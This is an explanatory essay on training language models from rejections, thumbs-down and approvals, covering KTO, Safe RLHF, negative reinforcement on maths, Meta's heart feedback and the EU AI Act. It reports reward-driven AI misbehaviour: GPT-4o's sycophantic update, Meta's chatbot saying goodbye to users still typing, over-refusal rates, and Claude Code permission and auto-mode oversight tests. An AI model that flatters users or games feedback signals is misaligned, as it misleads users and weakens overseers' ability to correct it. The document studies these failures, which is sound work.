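Reviewers' standards also change over time. Voters on Chatbot Arena became harsher towards models that had not changed. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet "both are bad" votes rose slightly over that period, from 19.4% of all votes to 20.6%. The zero in a reward model trained on such votes therefore depends on when people cast them.

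Finally, the formula assumes that the odds between any two options do not depend on the other options. Suppose half of all reviewers would reject a reply shown alone, so that its score is zero. If the shop shows it beside an almost identical copy, the formula predicts that only a third will choose "neither". In practice, anyone who rejects the reply will probably reject the copy too, so the share stays at half. A reward model trained on such pairs would give the same reply a score of −0.69 instead of zero. Rho and Lee call the assumption a tolerable approximation in their setting, but *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that it fails in Chatbot Arena.

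### Ties are not rejections

Two answers can tie because both are good or because both are bad. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reproduces an annotation form that offered a single option for "equally good/bad", so the resulting data don't show which kind of tie an annotator meant.

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied draws in three public datasets of votes between AI models. Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong, and move their ratings closer together. They found that ignoring draws when updating the ratings usually improved predictions of later votes, by 1% to 3% in relative terms. Draws were 37% more likely than other results on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, while having similar ratings made almost no difference to how likely two models were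 to draw.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that ties on Chatbot Arena are concentrated among evenly matched models, which seems to contradict this. But it compares pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each, and averaging over that many votes can reveal a tendency too weak to help predict a single vote. Tang and colleagues recorded only wins, losses and draws, so their results don't show whether voters who called a draw would have accepted the answers.

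Some public datasets now record "both bad" separately from ties, including LMArena's July 2025 release of about 140,000 conversations. However, the rejected answers stay in the conversation. If the voter continues, two new models take over, and each receives one of those answers as context.

Information can also disappear when someone reuses a dataset. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* converts the same votes to numbers, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for either a loss or "both bad". A researcher cannot tell from a zero whether the other answer was better or also unacceptable.

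### Labels that set an absolute standard

Rule-violation labels can provide a zero point without an outside option. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to check each response against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The workers then separately compared responses to the same prompt for harmlessness and for helpfulness. From the labels and the harmlessness comparisons, Dai and colleagues trained a "cost model" that gives more harmful responses higher scores. For each label they added the term

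$$-\log \sigma\bigl(s(y)\,C(y)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $C(y)$ is the response's cost and $s(y)$ is $+1$ if it is harmful and $-1$ if it is harmless. This term pushes harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues point out that it works like a comparison with an imaginary response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Nobody has to write that response, because its score is zero by definition.

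*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) drops the comparisons and trains its cost model only on safe and unsafe labels. It treats any content that someone could use maliciously as unsafe, whatever the user intended. Under either scheme, a label covers only the listed faults. A checker looking for dangerous content might well pass the 45-day reply, even though a customer who misses the returns deadline because of it has a legitimate complaint.

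Training may not enforce a zero point for every output. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but found this difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Very harmless responses can therefore offset harmful ones.

Graded labels can set a standard for general quality as well as safety. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to ordinary comparisons. Its reward model predicts the probability of each grade on a numerical scale, and the labels teach it which part of the scale to use. Adding them changed average accuracy on standard tests by between −0.3 and +0.7 percentage points, depending on model size. These tests mostly check whether a reward model can pick the better response, so they would barely detect better judgments of acceptability. The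 paper's claim that the scores reflect absolute quality relies on a separate analysis of them.

Claims that a reward model is "calibrated" need similar care. *WildReward* (2026) trains on conversations with real users and reports an average calibration error of only 2.76%. That figure measures how well the gap between two scores predicts which response is better. A model could have a low error on this measure even if its scores don't show whether either response was acceptable.

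### Learning from single verdicts

In thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, each output has its own label and doesn't have to be paired with another output. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to train a language model directly on such labels, without a separate reward model. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

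KTO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training. For a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, let

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the current model gives to the reply and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's probability. A positive value means that training has made the reply more likely. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of this quantity over replies that the current model would write, a measure of how far it has moved from the frozen copy. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

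$$L = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\bigl[1-\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\bigr] & \text{if the reply is desirable},\\ \lambda_U\bigl[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\bigr] & \text{if it is undesirable}. \end{cases}$$

Training pushes desirable replies above the reference point and undesirable ones below it. The number $\beta$ controls how quickly the effect levels off. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and a reply is 15 units above the reference point, its loss is 0.18 times $\lambda_D$ if it is desirable and 0.82 times $\lambda_U$ if it is undesirable.

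Calculating $z_0$ exactly would be slow, because the model would have to generate many new replies. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair prompts with replies to other prompts in the same small batch, average $r$ over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let an overseer set how much desirable and undesirable labels count. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. The shop's reviewer approved 370 replies and, with a reject button, rejected 130, so if each approval has a weight of 1, each rejection should have a weight of about 1.9 to 2.8. For tasks where avoiding bad outputs matters more, such as preventing toxic text, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving rejections more total weight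 than approvals.

The loss becomes almost flat when a reply is far from the reference point. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reply 60 units away has only about 1% of the influence it would have at the reference point. This protects the model from some mislabelled examples, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that training may also ignore important examples that are hard to learn. If training has already made a bad reply much more likely, correctly rejecting it could have little effect.

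Comparisons do not show whether an output is acceptable, and neither does KTO's reference point, which depends on how the model has changed. The reviewers' standard enters only through their labels. In most of their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues made these labels from comparisons by calling each winner desirable and each loser undesirable, which they describe as a naive assumption. If the shop did this with the 45-day and 60-day replies, it would train the assistant to tell customers 45 days. Reviewers with a thumbs-down button would mark both replies as undesirable.

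### When the system can show nothing

Cursor, a code editor, predicts a programmer's next edit and may display it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained in September 2025 how the company trains this feature on acceptances and rejections. In their simplified example, the model receives a reward of 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if she rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

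$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

With a reward of 0.75 for acceptance and -0.25 for rejection, a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Showing a suggestion is worthwhile only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. More generally, rewards of $1-t$ for acceptance and $-t$ for rejection set the cut-off at $t$, so an overseer can choose $t$ based on how much harm an unwanted output would do. With a cut-off of 25%, most suggestions near the cut-off will be rejected, which may be fine for code that a programmer can ignore but not for a reply that goes straight to a customer.

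Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of each suggestion. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities, users accepted about the same number of suggestions from each, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, and nearly all of the reduction came from suggestions that users did not accept.

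The method also depends on what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system, modelled on Cursor's approach, that records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. The system therefore records a rejection when a programmer spends 15 seconds checking a long suggestion, even if she was about to accept it.

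## What happens when a model is trained on approvals alone or on rejections alone?

Cursor trains its suggestion model on both acceptances and rejections. Other developers have trained language models on only one of the two, which makes it easier to see what each contributes.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to its messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts to train a language model. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. The researchers labelled those messages 1 and all others 0, so a message the user hated got the same label as one she liked but didn't react to.

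Meta then trained a reward model on a million of these examples to predict the chance of a heart. Hearted messages made up 10% of the examples, far above their natural rate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested those versions on live users.

Next, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot. All three learned from a reward model for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and another for safety, weighted 0.3. They differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

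| | Hearts ignored | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of hearts, compared with ignoring them | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Safety violations on a test set | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests on a test set | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The helpfulness score fell by 16% in the same version, but that percentage is hard to interpret because scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would turn the same fall into 2%.

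The goodbyes are easier to understand, because people often add a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts, and their replies were more cheerful. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

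Users give hearts based on the kind of reply as well as its quality. A correct answer about a returns policy is less likely to get a heart than a warm farewell. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

### Would a reject button have helped?

Meta AI already had a thumbs-down button. New users whose share of thumbs-down on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. Han and colleagues chose hearts for the reward because they had the strongest positive link with staying. They left out thumbs-down, so nobody knows what including it would have done, but it looks more likely to have prevented some of the harms than others.

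Unwanted goodbyes are probably the easiest failure to correct with rejections. A user who asks a question and gets "Bye!" knows that something is wrong, and with enough rejections the reward model would learn which goodbyes were welcome. Missing follow-up questions would be harder to correct, because the user never sees the question the chatbot failed to ask. She will also reject a false statement only if she notices that it is false.

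The reward model gave low scores to some valid refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a message that turns down their request. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety reward. A reject button could have made the problem worse, because many users whose requests were refused would presumably have pressed thumbs-down, giving the reward model stronger evidence against refusing. A professional checker who knew the safety policy could have approved the valid refusals.

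### Flattery with a thumbs-down button

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

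Training on either button could reward flattery. A user who describes a bad business plan has no reason to press thumbs-down if the chatbot praises it, but she may well do so if the chatbot points out the flaws.

The case shows that a button for negative ratings is not enough to prevent sycophancy, but it doesn't show that the ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the same update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

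Before the release, some expert testers also told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Their objections were advisory, and OpenAI went ahead because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on such judgements, even when the numbers look good.

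### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a small bias in a reward can become a large bias in a model. Suppose a customer writes, "I have 60 days to return this, right?" Some of the assistant's possible replies agree with her and others correct her. As in the procedure that Ziegler and colleagues used, training pursues reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ is

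$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original probability, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ measures how strongly training pursues it. Say that half of the original replies agree with the customer, and that agreeing earns a reward of 1 while correcting her earns 0. The share that agree rises to 73% if $\beta$ is 1 and 88% if $\beta$ is 2. If the rewards were the other way round, it would fall to 27% and 12%.

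The effect is much smaller if the original model is confident of the facts. If only 1% of its replies agreed with the customer, training with $\beta$ at 1 would raise that to 2.7%.

The bias in the reward comes from reviewers comparing replies that agree with the customer against replies that correct the customer. Shapira and colleagues show that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the direction of the bias depends on the average log odds that the agreeing reply wins. Strong objections therefore count for more than mild preferences. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies each win 57% of their votes against the correction, while the tenth endorses something dangerous and wins only 5%. Agreement wins 52% of all votes, but its average log odds are slightly negative, so the reward on average favours correcting the customer.

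The researchers measured how common the bias is using factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of drafts made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

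Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because she may share the mistake. They have not tested this, but anyone who rates a chatbot's answers to her own questions is in that position. A customer who believes she has 60 days could reject the correct reply in good faith.

They propose a penalty on agreeing with false beliefs, just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. In the example with the 60-day customer, the penalty would be 1. It amounts to a very specific rejection, and applying it requires recognising that the customer is wrong and that the reply agrees with her.

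### Learning from mistakes alone

The best-known evidence for training on rejections comes from mathematics, where a program can check each answer. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The models wrote eight answers to each problem. Training used only the correct answers in one condition, making them more likely, and only the wrong answers in another, making them less likely.

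The researchers measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a high pass@256 shows that the model can still produce at least one correct answer in many varied attempts. The table gives the results in per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new MATH problems and on the 2025 AIME, a harder competition.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
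|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, by a standard method (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalising only mistakes raised accuracy on MATH almost as much as the standard method did. Rewarding only correct answers also raised accuracy, but the model could then solve fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each than it could before training. The AIME figures are less reliable because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

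The contrast was larger for Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length before answering but had that mode switched off. Training on wrong answers alone brought its MATH accuracy to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it achieves with the mode on, while training on correct answers alone did not improve its accuracy.

These differences come from how training uses the labels, since both conditions started from the same information. The program checked every answer, so anyone with a list of the correct ones could work out which were wrong. The experiment provides little evidence about what an overseer loses when reviewers can't reject outputs. It suggests that an overseer who knows which outputs are bad should train on them directly.

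### Why penalties preserve variety

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities $\pi_v$. When the model has chosen token $s$ and the answer turns out to be wrong, Zhu and colleagues' analysis has training change the score $z_v$ of each token $v$ in proportion to

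$$\Delta z_v \propto \begin{cases} -\pi_s(1-\pi_s) & \text{if } v = s,\\ \pi_s\,\pi_v & \text{if } v \ne s. \end{cases}$$

If the answer is correct, the signs are reversed. Suppose that a problem has two valid next steps, A and B, and one tempting mistake, C. One update of size 1 has these effects:

| | Valid step A | Valid step B | Mistake C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 20% | 40% |
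| After rewarding A | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| After penalising C | 47% | 22% | 31% |

Rewarding step A makes step B less likely, even though B is also valid. Over many updates, the model can end up with only one way of solving the problem and no alternative when it fails. Penalising the invalid step C makes both A and B more likely.

Zhu and colleagues point out two other advantages. The penalty is small for tokens the model was almost certain to choose, so training does little damage to common grammar in a wrong answer. Training also stops penalising a mistake once the model stops making it.

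However, the protection is incomplete, because repeated penalties can still favour answers that were already more likely. In the example, A was twice as likely as B before the penalty and about 2.2 times as likely afterwards. Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone, but not when they also rewarded correct answers at a tenth of the weight.

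The method also needs a model that can already produce good answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve 96.9% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts. Zhu and colleagues studied only Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning. The shop's assistant may almost never write "30 days", in which case penalising "45 days" would mostly make "60 days", "90 days" and "a year" more likely. A reviewer who writes down the correct limit gives the assistant that information directly, which no number of rejections would do.

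### Learning from rejected replies

It is harder to check whether a reply is harmful than whether a sum is correct. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) used a dataset in which people had compared pairs of replies. They found that some of the preferred replies were harmful too, as one would expect if reviewers sometimes have to choose between two bad options. They therefore discarded the preferred replies and trained their model on the rejected ones.

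The D²O method makes a rejected reply less likely relative to 11 replies that the model wrote itself. The model's own replies are included so that it moves away from the rejected reply without losing its ability to write. The table compares D²O with other ways of training the Alpaca-7B model. Reward models produced the first two scores, and GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's replies were better than the original model's.

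| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Preferred replies only | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35% |
| Rejected replies only, with a plain penalty | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
| Both, as pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| Rejected replies and the model's own (D²O) | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |

Duan and colleagues say that the plain penalty caused "catastrophic unlearning", in which a model loses useful abilities, but their figures suggest that it had very little effect. Harmfulness barely fell, and the score on a general knowledge test stayed the same.

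D²O did much better, but it relied on more than human rejections. The researchers also gave the model instructions, including moral ones, for writing the anchor replies. Without those instructions, harmfulness fell only to 1.09, so much of the benefit depended on somebody describing good behaviour. The "rejected" replies had only lost comparisons, so some of them may have been acceptable.

The researchers later added examples of good replies while training a different model, Phi-3-mini. The harmfulness score hardly changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, but the helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78. This is consistent with the idea that rejections mainly remove harmful content, while good examples show the model how to be useful.

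### Which mistakes teach the most

Some errors may deserve more of a reviewer's time than others. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write mathematical solutions that look sound but reach the wrong answer. They then trained three models, which had already had reinforcement learning on mathematics, to prefer their own correct solutions to these plausible errors. For comparison, they repeated the training with ordinary errors picked from sampled answers.

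| Model | Before this training | With ordinary errors | With plausible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.4 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 | 28.3 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 24.0 | 24.8 |

The figures are averages over seven tests. Plausible errors improved every model by at most 0.6 points, while ordinary errors made every model worse. Most ordinary errors were obvious failures of logic. The plausible ones were more often false facts or misapplied theorems in an otherwise coherent argument.

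In the shop, this suggests that rejecting a polite, well-written reply that has the wrong limit is more useful than rejecting gibberish. But a hurried reviewer is also more likely to approve the polite reply.

### When penalties damage a model

Penalising a reply always makes other replies more likely, but not necessarily the right ones. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) studies this problem in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. When training keeps penalising a reply that is already unlikely, probability can concentrate on whatever the model already favours, making the preferred reply and unrelated replies less likely too.

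Suppose a model chooses among four answers with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and the second answer is correct. One update of size 1 that lowers the logarithm of the last answer's probability changes the probabilities to about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. Penalizing an answer the model hardly ever gave has made the correct answer less likely.

Zhu and colleagues' method has some protection against this because it penalises only answers the model has just written, so it seldom penalises an answer that the model has nearly stopped giving. Training on a stored file of rejected replies lacks this protection. *Gradient-Gated DPO* recommends weakening the penalty only for replies that are already improbable, because many other rejections are still informative.

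Penalizing a bad answer can also penalize its good parts. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) examines models that search for information before answering and are trained with one score for the whole attempt. In one case, a wrong attempt was almost identical to a correct one, so the penalty fell on nearly the same words that made the correct attempt work. This complicates the advice to use plausible errors, since they are useful because they resemble correct answers.

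Training can visibly damage a model's output when penalties persistently outweigh rewards. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes search models that, under these conditions, began producing a mixture of letters and symbols, and eventually endless repetition. The suggested explanation is that many wrong answers were written in good language, so penalizing them also pushed the model away from good language, and there were too few correct answers to counteract this.

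Other models nearly stop writing. In *DISPO* (2026), removing a limit on penalties for already unlikely words drove response length towards zero, and accuracy also fell quickly. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) examines attempts to shorten reasoning by penalising the length of wrong answers. Even a weight of 0.01 on this penalty made training collapse, with the model cutting its reasoning short. Training remained stable with a yes-or-no penalty on wrong answers, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to train on a simple reject button.

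### The case for prohibitions

Quan Cheng of Tsinghua University draws a much broader conclusion from the success of negative training. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that AI developers should concentrate on learning what people reject instead of what they prefer. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whether one reply is better than another depends on accuracy, tone, detail and many other qualities. The right balance changes with the user and the situation, so no finite set of rules or examples can specify it.
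2. A comparison reduces all of this to a single choice. Agreement with the user tends to go with perceived quality, so reward models learn to value agreement, and more comparisons will not solve the problem.
3. Errors are different. A statement is false or a rule is broken regardless of the reply's other qualities, and a checker can establish this separately for each error. The list of prohibitions is therefore finite.
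4. Each new prohibition rules out some replies and never readmits any that an earlier one excluded, so the set of permitted replies can only shrink.
5. After enough prohibitions, nearly everything that remains is acceptable.

Cheng compares this to the philosopher Karl Popper's view of science, in which one counterexample can refute a general claim but no number of confirming cases can prove it. The paper presents no new experiments. It cites Zhu and colleagues, Duan and colleagues, and KTO, although KTO learns from approvals as well as rejections.

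Cheng concedes that prohibitions may not be able to define helpfulness, creativity and tone, and would keep preference learning for them. Cheng's thesis is therefore strongest as a claim about safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency.

### Where the argument breaks down

The second premise is too strong. Shapira and colleagues found that the average reward was higher for agreement on a large minority of prompts, but not on most, even though the reward models had learned from preferences. The GPT-4o update also became sycophantic even though its training signal included rejections. Cheng could fairly reply that a thumbs-down expresses a user's taste, whereas a checker can verify whether a prohibition was broken. In that case, the advantage comes from having a clear standard and someone able to apply it, and verified approvals would have the same advantage.

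The kettle example is a problem for the third premise. There are endless wrong limits, so separate prohibitions on 45 days, 60 days and 90 days could never cover them all. The general rule "do not state a false limit" does, but applying it requires knowing that the limit is 30 days. The rule is short only because it relies on that positive fact, which is recorded elsewhere. What is prohibited can also change. If the shop extends its limit to 45 days for Christmas, "45 days" becomes the correct reply.

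The fourth premise is sound. If $S$ is the set of all possible replies and $B_i$ is the set that prohibition $i$ rules out, the replies left after $n$ prohibitions are

$$F_n = S \setminus (B_1 \cup B_2 \cup \dots \cup B_n),$$

and adding another prohibition can never make this set larger. But a set can shrink steadily without its contents getting better. The fifth premise also requires the prohibitions to remove nearly all of the bad replies while leaving some good ones.

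An empty reply is useless, but it breaks none of Cheng's example prohibitions against generating malware, inventing citations, revealing private data and contradicting established facts. Penalties can push training towards such replies, as happened with the models whose responses shrank towards nothing. Cheng predicts that more capable models will give shorter, denser replies because they know more about what to leave out. Short replies alone would be poor evidence for this, since a damaged model can also give them.

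Prohibiting unhelpful replies, the obvious fix, makes all of the first premise's claims about preferences apply again, because whether a reply is helpful depends on who is asking and why.

Rules that only forbid saying certain things never conflict, because silence satisfies all of them. Conflict becomes possible when a rule also forbids withholding information. Suppose a shop forbids its assistant to reveal private data or to leave a customer without the information she needs for a refund. A customer who received a kettle as a gift asks for the buyer's name, which the refund form requires. The assistant must break one of the rules. Someone has to decide which rule matters more, and that decision is a preference.

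Meta's figures show a similar tension between answering harmful requests and refusing acceptable ones. The version that gave hearts a weight of 0.1 refused fewer acceptable requests than the version that ignored them, but it produced more safety violations. An overseer who wants to prohibit both faults still has to decide how much of one to accept in order to reduce the other.

Finally, the mathematical results depend on a program that checks every answer against a known solution, whereas human reviewers skip outputs and make mistakes. Of the 130 replies that the shop's reviewer looked at and did not approve, 40 were good. Training on her rejections alone would push the assistant away from those 40 as well as the 90 bad ones.

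An experiment by Di and colleagues gives some idea of the harm that penalising correct solutions might do. When they dropped the requirement that the "wrong" solutions used in training actually be wrong, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on five mathematics tests fell to 27.0, compared with 34.5 with the requirement and 33.3 with no extra training.

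## Do people use a power to reject, and are their rejections right?

People who can reject an AI output may let it through without looking, or reject the wrong ones.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, will soon require companies to give people this power. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the rule on human oversight, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can stop the system safely with a button or something similar. The design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for police and border control, nobody may act on a match until two competent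 people have separately confirmed it.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The law can give people a way to reject outputs, but it can't ensure that they use it well.

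### Saying no to a coding agent

Some of the most recent figures on how often users reject an AI's actions or plans come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Until August 2026, it asked users by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

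Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. But careful users would also approve 97% of commands if only 3% were bad. The contrast with plans doesn't show which explanation is right, because rejecting a plan may be a way to ask for changes, and a plan in ordinary language is easier to judge than a line of code.

The 97% covers only the prompts people still saw, and many users had given approval in advance. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

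### Approving each step or interrupting the work

Users who let Claude Code act without asking for approval can still interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users do both more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

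Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of closer attention. Someone who approves each step can object at the next prompt, so she has less need to interrupt. If she turns the prompts off, she has to interrupt to object, so her interruptions can rise even if she objects no more often than before. Experienced users may also have been different from the start, since people who dislike the tool probably give up long before their 750th session.

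Many interruptions aren't rejections. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases the user already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). An overseer who treated every interruption as a rejection would penalise some good work.

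Unlike a permission prompt, an interruption works only if the user notices the problem in time, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Noticing too late matters much more when an agent deletes a database than when it makes an edit the user can undo. In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents that use Anthropic's models, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible.

Prompts become less practical as tasks get longer. In the same sample, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions, which it does more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions let the user object when the agent is unsure, although Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

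### When a rejection is informative

A rejection helps an overseer find bad outputs only if reviewers are more likely to reject bad outputs than good ones. Let $b$ be the share of outputs that are bad, $h$ the chance that a reviewer rejects a bad one, and $f$ the chance that she rejects a good one. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a rejected output is bad:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{reject})}{P(\text{good} \mid \text{reject})} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{h}{f}.$$

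A rejection carries no information if the reviewer is as likely to reject a good reply as a bad one ($h = f$). The shop's reviewer rejects 90% of the bad replies she reads and 10% of the good ones, so her rejection multiplies the odds that a reply is bad by nine.

To measure $h$, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the "approval fatigue" described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, though hurried testers may also have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

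The testers had little to lose, because the code was not their own. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

Auto mode, a program that blocks actions it classes as risky, did much better than the testers on the same commands, stopping 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six that auto mode let through, so letting either one block a command would have stopped 943.

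These figures give $h$ but not $f$. Both are needed, because a reviewer can catch every dangerous command by rejecting everything. Anthropic did not report how often the testers or auto mode rejected safe commands in the experiment. It says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode works without slowing legitimate tasks. The 10% figure cannot show this, because some of the blocks may have been mistakes.

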